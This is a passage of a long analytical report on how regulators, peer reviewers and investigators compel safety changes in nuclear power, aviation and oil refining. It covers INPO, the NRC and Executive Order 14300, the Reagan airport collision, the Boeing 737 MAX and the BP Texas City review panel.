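INPO can't close a reactor or fine anyone. But chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Operators also have reason to worry about the worst operators among them, because by law they must share the cost of a large accident at any American reactor, and such an accident could turn the public against all of them.

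*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Peer pressure removed the company's chairman and president only after this shutdown. They left soon after INPO told the board, early in 1988, how poor it thought the management was.

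The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has done similar work worldwide since 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its members are the operators themselves, including every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, reviews plants only when a government invites it. Its teams return after a year or two to see what has changed.

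| | Who is reviewed | Who sees the results | Where pressure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | American plants | The operator; NRC staff may read reports | Other chief executives, the insurer |
| WANO | Plants worldwide | The operator | Other operators |
| IAEA plant reviews | Plants whose governments ask | The public, unless the government objects | The host government, publicity |
| European topical reviews | National regulators and their plants | The public | Other countries' regulators |

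A typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one a year two decades later. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also regulated more strictly after Three Mile Island, and owners had learned that a reactor makes money only when it runs. Nobody assigned plants to INPO at random, so its share of the improvement is impossible to isolate.

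External reviews have also clearly failed. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Tokyo Electric Power belonged to WANO before the 2011 disaster at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, but WANO's reviewers at the time looked mainly at how staff ran a plant, and hardly at whether its design could survive a large tsunami. After the disaster, WANO added design and emergency planning to its reviews and cut the usual interval between them from six years to four. In 2007, an IAEA team had judged Japan's nuclear regulator to be effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power, but investigators appointed by the Japanese parliament after the disaster concluded that the operators had captured the regulator.

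INPO and WANO defend secrecy by arguing that engineers speak more frankly when nobody will quote them in court or in a newspaper. The argument is plausible, and American judges have given it some weight. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

The objection to confidential peer review is that people living near a plant bear the risk but cannot learn its grade or whether the operator fixed what its peers found. Secrecy does less harm where a regulator can read the reports and inspects the plant itself, because the regulator can then act on a fault that the peers tolerate. Confidential peer review is therefore a reasonable supplement to public inspection but a bad replacement for it. Operators could meet part of the objection by publishing the grades a year late while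 keeping the interviews private.

### Britain, Europe and Japan

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) puts sites under routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention. These levels are public, and a higher one brings more inspection and more of senior officials' time. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, October 2026), reproduced from New Civil Engineer, lists EDF's Hartlepool power station under significantly enhanced attention. The station had been under enhanced attention with an agreed improvement plan, but incidents kept rising. EDF reported 36 between January 2025 and May 2026. Most concerned ordinary workplace safety, and some injured workers. ONR still judged the reactors safe to operate.

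In the same annual report, ONR kept Dounreay under enhanced attention, criticised industrial safety at Sellafield and asked for better periodic safety reviews at Sizewell B. Enhanced attention is not itself an order, but it has force because the licence lets ONR require an operator to obtain consent before restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown. An operator that ignores a warning may need that consent months later.

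The European Union applies peer review to whole countries. A 2014 change in the law requires national regulators to jointly examine one safety topic at least every six years. They began with ageing equipment in 2017 and turned to fire protection in 2023. Each country publishes its own assessment, experts from the others question it, and the government must plan how to act on their findings. The reviewers can't order a plant to install a fire door, but the country's own regulator can, so the process is a useful way to get outside advice to a body with the power to enforce it.

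Even a regulator that can refuse permission to restart a plant depends on honest data. Japan's Hamaoka plant, on a coast where a very large earthquake is likely, has been shut since May 2011. Its operator, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of the reactors, and had to show they could withstand the strongest shaking expected at the site. It told the regulator it had simulated 20 versions of an earthquake and used the one closest to the average.

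In January 2026 Chubu admitted that its staff may not have done so. They had apparently generated many sets of waves and chosen the result they preferred. In some cases they picked the wave first and then assembled 19 others that made it look average. If the chosen waves were too weak, engineers would have designed the plant's defences for too small an earthquake.

The regulator had received an outside tip the year before. Its chairman called the conduct a fabrication, and the regulator suspended the restart review and inspected Chubu's headquarters. Chubu appointed a panel of outside lawyers to investigate. Because the reactors were shut and needed approval to run, the regulator could stop the process at once and leave Chubu to repair its case. But the regulator's own reviewers had accepted Chubu's earthquake estimate in 2023, and without the tip they might never have learned of the conduct.

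### Who controls the American regulator

The NRC's vote on Millstone was a meaningful check because its members could vote no. Congress had created the agency in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, and a president could dismiss a member only for cause.

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. It also gave the agency 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on extending the operation of existing ones. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the government would enforce the deadlines by limiting the fees that the NRC can charge. The order also called for the agency to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety.

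The government argues that the old NRC was so slow that it did harm. According to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order notes that the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two approved since then have entered commercial operation. This comparison blames the regulator for too much, because cheap gas and cost overruns also stopped projects. But the argument has some merit, because failing to build a reactor also affects safety if people burn coal instead.

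Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman whose term ran to 2029. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025) quoted a White House spokeswoman as saying that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause, contrary to law. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the dismissal an attack on the agency's independence.

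The Supreme Court has since strengthened the president's power to dismiss regulators. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that he could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition, without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the ruling directly covers only that agency but leaves similar protections at other agencies legally doubtful. Jud Mathews, a law professor, goes further in The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), arguing that the NRC is no longer independent. He seems right about the court's reasoning, since the only exception it made for an agency with real power was the central bank.

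The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures from Congress's auditors cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which defends the changes. The NRC dismissed only four people, and nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned. Most of the officials and outsiders the auditors consulted were not worried about safety, though the auditors thought it too soon to judge whether the new procedures had made up for the losses. But Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported.

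Supporters can point to the first BWRX-300, a small reactor whose construction the NRC approved in September after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. An agency can save months by dropping duplicated paperwork, so speed alone doesn't show that the work was careless. The proposed cuts to inspection are more troubling. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reported an internal proposal to reduce annual inspection hours by 40%, although the resident inspectors at each plant would stay. An inspector told her that NRC staff had found significant faults that the plants had missed. If more checking by the industry itself is to replace those hours, the secrecy of INPO's reports becomes a more serious problem.

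A smaller change concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts that Congress established in 1957 and that now advises the NRC. Under a rule published on 17 November, the committee would lose its right to recommend new regulations and require the NRC to answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that the NRC would also no longer have to send the committee applications to renew reactor licences. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the experts could then concentrate on novel and important questions, and the committee's own chairman supports the rule. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

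The NRC still has its legal powers, including the power to keep a reactor shut. Courts can still overturn an unlawful licence, though usually only after the NRC has granted it. Mathews also suggests that insurers could charge careless operators more and that Congress could hold hearings. But an NRC member who votes against a restart that the president wants now risks dismissal, and that risk may influence votes even if no president threatens it. Political pressure can also favour safety, as King's did in Maine, but King could only make public requests, while a president may be able to remove the person deciding.

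### Britain's review of its nuclear regulators

Britain has also pressed its regulators to move faster. In 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to review them. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed slow government decisions, weak commercial incentives and a culture of extreme risk aversion, and called for a "radical reset". The taskforce made 47 recommendations in November.

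The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 of the Fingleton Review's recommendations within weeks. Starmer also sent the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) a formal statement of his expectations. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* quotes him asking regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. This is a gentler form of political control than dismissing a member of a regulatory body, because inspectors can still refuse consent for a particular reactor, although they know ministers hope they will grant it.

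Some recommendations needed little more than cooperation between officials. By March 2026 ONR was setting itself up as the lead regulator for projects that several agencies oversee, according to its *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). The plan is to create a single Commission for Nuclear Regulation later. In September ONR published a policy on how inspectors should use established good practice, and said the policy would not lower safety standards.

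Progress elsewhere has been slower. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank that campaigns for economic growth, counted significant headway on only 10 of the 47 by September 2026. It also found that departments were missing even their own revised dates, and that some promised clarifications, including one on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). "Significant headway" is a matter of judgement, and the Centre wants the reforms to go faster. Ten months is also a short time for changes that need new law. Still, by the Centre's count, the government had made significant headway on only about a fifth of the review, even though it had commissioned the review, agreed with all of it and faced no resistant operator.

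## Who can compel an airline or aircraft maker to change?

In American aviation, Congress has split the jobs of investigating and giving orders between two agencies, whereas nuclear regulators do both. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the 2009 Metro collision in Washington, establishes why aircraft crash and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, decides whether to require them.

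Most of the FAA's power comes from the certificates that aircraft makers and airlines need to operate. A maker needs one for each design and another for the factory that builds it. Every finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers, and an airline needs a certificate of its own. The FAA can suspend these certificates or fine the holder. It can also issue an airworthiness directive, an enforceable order to correct a dangerous fault in every aircraft of one type. If the fault is serious enough, the directive grounds the planes until their owners fix it.

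### The duty to respond

The NTSB can't compel an airline or aircraft maker to change. But under section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must answer each NTSB recommendation addressed to the secretary in writing within 90 days. The secretary can agree to adopt all or part of a recommendation or refuse it, but must give a timetable for anything to be adopted and reasons for anything refused. The NTSB must publish the recommendation and the answer in a free online database. Every year the secretary must also tell Congress which recommendations on airlines the department has refused or not yet finished, and explain any missed dates.

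The law on replies to NTSB recommendations binds only the Secretary of Transportation, and it sets no penalty for a late or weak answer. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks all other recipients, including manufacturers and airlines, to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, but they are not required to. In British rail, by contrast, the regulator must follow up with the company.

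The NTSB itself judges whether the response is good enough. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients carried out the recommended action in 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That is a good record for an agency that cannot compel action, but over 2,300 recommendations were closed without the action, and the 82% figure excludes those still open. NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* lists 1,143 open recommendations at the end of September 2025, 300 of them in aviation.

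The FAA's recent record is worse than the average. In 2025 the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable, and it was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to another 60 that remained open. One year is a small sample, but *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found a similar pattern since 2000. Of the 1,396 recommendations the NTSB had made to the FAA in that period, it had either closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after a later crash.

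### Why the investigators can't give orders

Congress moved the NTSB out of the transportation department in 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that an accident may call the department's own rules and oversight into question, so an investigator inside the department would seem to have a conflict of interest.

The reasons for denying the investigator enforcement powers are slightly different from the reasons for separating it from the regulator. If the NTSB could order an airline to change its procedures, it would sometimes have to investigate a crash that its own order had failed to prevent or had caused. Witnesses might also say less to someone who could fine their employer. And an investigator who doesn't have to write the rule can recommend the safest course without first proving that it is affordable.

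Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency's rules need a cost-benefit analysis and the NTSB's recommendations don't. So the FAA will sometimes be right to refuse a recommendation. A rule that costs a billion dollars and saves one life in twenty years is probably a poor use of the money.

Delay is harder to defend. In 2016, after a charter jet crashed in Akron, Ohio, the NTSB asked the FAA to require data recorders on charter flights and monitoring of what they record. It has repeated the request five times, prompted by later crashes that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the eight others aboard his helicopter. Recorders don't directly prevent crashes, so nobody can say how many of these people the rule would have saved. But ten years is enough time for the FAA to decide whether to adopt it.

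The separation still seems worth keeping, because an investigator who had to justify the cost of every recommendation would probably recommend less, and the public would never learn which protections the cheaper rule had left out. The law imposes no consequence on the FAA when it falls behind its own timetable.

The NTSB's independence has also become less secure. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and by November 2026 two of its five seats were vacant. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which weakened the position of nuclear commissioners, may make such dismissals harder to challenge.

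### The collision near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet landing at Reagan airport, just outside Washington. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. Where the two paths crossed, a helicopter at its maximum permitted height could be only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

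The FAA already had data showing the danger. From October 2021 to December 2024, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In its final report, the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting the route so close to the approach path, for not reviewing it regularly, and for not acting on earlier recommendations to reduce the collision risk.

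Another, much older warning concerned ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry the receiver. The NTSB had been recommending such equipment for decades, according to Salina Post's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reported the NTSB's estimate that an alert based on ADS-B could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The helicopter was not broadcasting, because of the Army's security concerns, but ground stations can relay an aircraft's radar position to other planes' receivers.

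The first recommendations took effect quickly. In March 2025, long before it finished its investigation, the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to keep helicopters off that stretch of the route when planes were using the runway, and to find them another route. The transportation secretary acted immediately, and the FAA turned its restrictions into a formal rule the following January. When the NTSB made the request, 67 people had just died, and the changes were cheap, specific and entirely within the FAA's control.

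The final report, in January 2026, contained 75 findings and 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and others. According to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*, one recommendation was to suspend "visual separation", in which a controller lets a pilot take over avoiding nearby traffic by sight. Much of the argument since has been about the cost of the receivers to airlines and the armed forces' reluctance to reveal where their aircraft are.

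The FAA could have required receivers in civil aircraft by regulation but hadn't, so the pilots' union and the victims' families went to Congress. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, with the Pentagon's support. The Pentagon withdrew that support days before the House of Representatives voted in February, citing cost and security, and the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. In April the House passed a different bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reported that the NTSB had criticised an earlier draft but thought the amended bill would address its recommendations. The families still objected that the bill relied on technology that wasn't yet available to buy, which they said would give the industry a reason to ask for waivers.

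In July the NTSB's chairwoman complained that the country had made no progress on closing many of the gaps (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). In October the Army published its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On 17 November, senators announced a deal on civil aircraft but not on military ones. Senator Ted Cruz expected Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to Funk (2026) in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk*.

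| Measure | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping helicopters off the route near the runway | FAA | In force since March 2025 |
| Flights at the Pentagon's heliport | FAA | Suspended since May 2025 |
| Army training flights near the airport | Army, after an FAA review | Postponed, possibly until January |
| Independent review of the airport's airspace | Congress | Law since 3 February 2026 |
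| Receivers in civil aircraft | Congress | Agreed in principle, not yet law |
| Equipment in military aircraft | Congress | No agreement |

Twenty-two months after the collision, the main measure Congress had enacted for the airport was another review. Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Delivers Floor Remarks on ALERT Act* (2026) reported that the transportation department must carry it out. The department is an awkward choice because it includes the FAA, whose route the NTSB had blamed.

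The Army's helicopter flights show how a condition of operation can help while Congress delays. The Army planned to resume training near the airport in December but postponed after lawmakers and the NTSB objected. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported that the FAA would conduct a safety review once the Army formally asked to return. While the Army waits for permission, its helicopters stay away from the airliners even if Congress doesn't act.

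### How Boeing approved its own planes

The FAA has never employed enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers do some of the checking. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a unit of Boeing employees approves parts of the design, and sometimes finished planes, on the FAA's behalf. These engineers know the aircraft better than most outsiders could. But Boeing pays them and decides their promotions, which gives them much the same conflict of interest as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired.

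The FAA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX failed badly. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia until the plane hit the sea. In response, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots what to do. That December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the MAX fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

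A regulator's power to ground an aircraft is effective only if the regulator is willing to use it. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, but it waited until three days after the second, when China, the European Union and many others had already done so. The FAA seems to have trusted Boeing's account of the risk for too long.

The grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months. The directive that ended it required American airlines to install new software, among other things, before they could fly the plane again. The FAA also announced that its own staff would inspect each new MAX and issue its airworthiness certificate, which Boeing's unit had previously done (FAA, 2020). The agency would also approve every American airline's pilot training programme. These were precise fixes to a known fault, and no airline could carry passengers in a MAX without them.

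### Two reviews of how the FAA and Boeing worked

In April 2019, after the MAX was grounded, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review to find out why it had approved the design. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional regulators. The FAA had set the question and supplied some of the members, so it was partly reviewing itself. But each foreign regulator had to decide whether to let the MAX back into its own airspace, so the foreign regulators had a reason to be strict and the FAA had a reason to listen to them.

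The review, published in October 2019, found that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete system, which made it hard for FAA staff to see what it could do. The FAA office overseeing Boeing's unit had about 45 people, while the unit had about 1,500. There were also signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the unit.

The 12 recommendations were advisory, but Congress wrote several of the concerns behind them into law in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gave the FAA a say in who joins a manufacturer's unit and barred the manufacturer from interfering with the unit's work. Congress had held its own investigations and heard from the victims' families, so it might well have passed a similar law without the review. The review did give it a diagnosis that foreign regulators had endorsed.

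The same law required a panel of experts to examine safety culture at companies with these units. The FAA took two years to name the 24 members, who came from NASA, airlines, unions, other manufacturers and the FAA. One was an aerospace engineer whose sister died in the Ethiopian crash. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on over 250 interviews.

The panel's report of 26 February 2024 made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Senior managers described a commitment to safety that many employees did not recognise. Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation against the unit's members less likely, but managers could still affect their pay and prospects. Some workers were confused about how to report a hazard or doubted that their reports would stay anonymous. The panel could not order Boeing to fix any of these problems.

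### The door plug and the production limit

By then an accident had given the review panel's findings more weight. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. Workers had opened the plug during manufacturing without recording it as required, so nobody knew to check the bolts.

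The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers properly. It also blamed the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not ensured that Boeing dealt with repeated faults of this kind. The accident happened five years after the MAX crashes, when the FAA had full legal access to the factory.

The NTSB reported 17 months after the accident, but the FAA acted much sooner. It grounded the affected planes within a day. On 24 January it told Boeing that MAX production could not rise above 38 planes a month until the FAA was satisfied with the company's quality control. Two days after the expert panel reported, the FAA also gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan that took account of the panel's findings, which Boeing could otherwise have set aside.

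A fine would have been much weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that the FAA sought $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one alleged violation, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the company's FAA unit to approve a MAX so Boeing could deliver it on time. The 2019 review had warned about this kind of pressure, and the 2020 law had forbidden it. If a new MAX sells for roughly $50 million, the fine would equal about 6% of the price of one plane, while building four more planes a month would add about $2.4 billion a year in sales.

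The FAA raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month in October 2025. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reported that in May 2026 Boeing passed another FAA review and began moving towards 47. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that with its current safety and quality processes, the Renton factory could not reach the 57 a month Boeing had once hoped for, so the company was opening another line elsewhere. By September a shortage of wings was slowing Boeing down, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

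It is hard to say how much of the improvement the limit caused. For much of 2024 Boeing was building fewer than 38 planes a month, partly because of a strike, so the limit reduced output less than it might seem. Several senior managers also lost their jobs because of the accident, and customers had their own reasons to demand better planes. The limit probably mattered most because it restricted future growth. Boeing had thousands of orders and large debts, and could increase production only by showing FAA inspectors that its existing lines were stable.

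The FAA gradually returned Boeing's power to certify finished planes, which it had taken away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reported that the FAA compared eight months of Boeing's results with its own, found them similar, and let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026.

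Comparing the faults found in Boeing's weeks with those found in the FAA's was a sensible test, because the planes came off the same lines and a lenient Boeing unit should have found fewer. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so it had a strong reason to be strict until the trial ended. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, never knew which readings someone would re-check. The FAA says it will keep inspecting and auditing the production lines. Unannounced re-checks of planes that Boeing has already approved would be the natural way to find out whether Boeing stays strict.

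### Closing a market to another country's airlines

The FAA cannot order another country's regulator to hire more inspectors, but it can often achieve a similar effect by limiting that country's airlines' access to American airports.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits national regulators against common standards and publishes the results, but it can't ground an airline. The FAA has run its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992 and puts each country it assesses in one of two categories. Airlines from a country in the lower one, Category 2, can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The European Union can go further and ban airlines from flying there. Since 2006 it has published a list of those it bans or restricts,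 and it can list every airline that a weak regulator oversees.

In December 2012, an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation. The FAA made its own assessment in September 2013. The Indian cabinet approved the hiring of 75 more full-time inspectors on 20 January 2014, too late to stop the FAA from downgrading India to Category 2 on 31 January. Air India and Jet Airways could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored Category 1 on 8 April 2015.

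The pressure evidently got India's government to spend money on its regulator, but it didn't keep the regulator well staffed. In 2025 an Indian parliamentary committee reported that about half of the directorate's posts were vacant, partly because the number of posts had grown with the industry. Foreign inspectors had checked in 2015 that India met the standard, and airlines' access to American airports didn't depend on how many of those posts stayed filled from month to month.

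Airlines also lose business for their regulator's failings, which is unfair. The usual answer is that airlines can lobby their own government much more effectively than a foreign official can. A Category 2 rating also lets existing flights continue, so it protects passengers less than the word "downgrade" suggests. It has little force over a country whose airlines don't want to fly to America.

The United States also faces some of this pressure. When other regulators closed their airspace to the MAX in March 2019, the FAA was defending a plane that much of the world would not accept, and it grounded the MAX within days. China did not let the MAX fly again until 2023, more than two years after the FAA did, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. Boeing had to satisfy regulators that neither it nor the American government had much control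 over.

### India's investigators and their ministry

Foreign regulators, insurers and manufacturers also have to decide whether to believe another country's accident reports. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, including 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, which is investigating the crash, found in its preliminary report that both engines lost power after their fuel switches moved to the cut-off position. Much of the press blamed the pilots. The captain's father and a pilots' federation asked the Supreme Court of India for an independent inquiry under a judge.

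The government replaced its investigation rules on 7 November 2025, during this dispute. Rule 11 lets the bureau's director general appoint the investigator in charge, who can gather evidence and demand records. Rule 12 lets the central government order a formal investigation whenever it thinks one is necessary. Under the rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and not to assign blame, in line with international standards.

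A legal analysis published by Mondaq objects that the bureau sits under the Ministry of Civil Aviation, which also contains the regulator. If the investigators find that the regulator missed something, they have to criticise another part of their own ministry. The analysis argues that outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a finding that clears the regulator is honest or just convenient, though it doesn't accuse anyone of bias.

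The analysis contrasts India with Britain, among others, but this contrast is weaker than it looks, because Britain's air accident investigators also report to the transport secretary and few people treat their reports as suspect. The important difference is probably that Britain's aviation regulator is a separate corporation outside the department. India could move its investigation bureau or its regulator out of the ministry, but either move would involve new legislation and a fight over budgets. The analysis proposes smaller steps that would still help, including published criteria for choosing the lead investigator, fixed terms for the bureau's leaders, and a right for the bureau to publish final reports without the regulator's approval. That right would be especially useful after the Ahmedabad crash, because the investigators may have to say whether the regulator had been checking Air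 India properly.

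## When does a review without legal force change an operator?

The expert panel that examined Boeing had no authority over the company, but the FAA did, and it made Boeing take account of the panel's findings. Other reviewers have had to rely on the operator's leaders to act on their findings. Three of the best-known reviews of this kind followed an explosion at a BP oil refinery, the loss of a space shuttle and the loss of a British military aircraft. Each time, the leaders promised to carry out nearly all of the recommendations.

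### BP's American refineries

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot give orders, began an inquiry. The refinery had a major hydrogen fire in July and another serious incident in August. Rather than wait for its final report, the Board urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel on safety at the company's refineries, and BP agreed the same day.

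BP also paid for the panel (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). The same conflict of interest corrupted factory audits in Gujarat, but this panel had some protections. Its chairman was James Baker, a former US secretary of state, and its ten other members included a union's refinery safety specialist and a former member of the Chemical Safety Board. Few of them are likely to have needed more work from BP. The panel held public meetings near all five refineries, and the Chemical Safety Board, which had asked for the review, would read the report. BP could comment on the draft's factual accuracy, but the panel decided what the report said.

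The panel had no power to demand evidence, but it gathered a lot of it. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) describes interviews with more than 700 people. Company lawyers attended many of the managers' interviews but none of the hourly workers'. An anonymous survey asked 10,298 employees and contractors for their views on 65 statements about safety, and 7,451 replied. The panel and its staff also read more than 340,000 pages of documents. BP withheld legally privileged papers, a few it called sensitive, and some emails.

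Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Whiting, Indiana, they looked at a tower protected by rupture disks, thin plates that burst to release dangerous pressure. A disk responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so pressure trapped behind it can stop it from bursting when it should. The consultants found trapped pressure at several disks. BP had recorded it in quarterly logs at seven of the eight disks for two years without fixing it. BP fixed the problem as soon as the consultants pointed it out.

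At Texas City, where the 15 people had died, the panel agreed to rely mainly on another auditor's work. BP had hired that auditor under a legal settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and did not want two similar audits at once. The panel insisted that the auditor have full access and that the panel's own consultants be allowed to watch the audit and do extra checks.

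The most important finding was that BP took its improving injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of leaks and explosions, which can kill many people at once. The rates had improved because BP had reduced slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. BP's auditors kept finding the same faults, which suggested that managers were not correcting the causes. Staff combined the figures for different refineries before safety data reached senior executives, so a bad refinery was hard to spot.

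Some of the panel's ten recommendations were too vague for anyone to check, such as the advice to "provide effective leadership". The ninth was much easier to check. In it, the panel asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor to report annually on progress for at least five years, and to publish the board's own account of that progress. BP's chief executive said the company would implement the recommendations, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007). In May 2007 the board appointed panel member Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive, as the monitor (PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007)). Wilson knew what the panel had meant by each recommendation, so BP's managers would have had trouble persuading him that a token change was enough. However, he reported to the board that had chosen him.

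In October 2009 OSHA returned to Texas City and proposed a penalty of $87.4 million, then the largest in its history. About $57 million was for hazards that BP had promised to correct under the 2005 settlement. The rest was for 439 new alleged violations. BP contested the penalty, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected hazards.

The promises BP broke were the legally binding ones, which suggests that legal force alone is not enough. The failures also suggest that the panel had limited effect. It had criticised BP for not following through on known faults, and a company that had corrected this would probably have kept promises it could be fined for breaking. OSHA learned of the failures by sending inspectors back.

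BP's board did change. In 2016, after BP had sold the Texas City refinery, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed a recommendation it had made to BP in 2007, judging that BP had acceptably met it by other means. The agency's *Status Change Summary* (2016) noted that BP had added several directors with relevant expertise and that a board committee regularly monitored the risk of major accidents.

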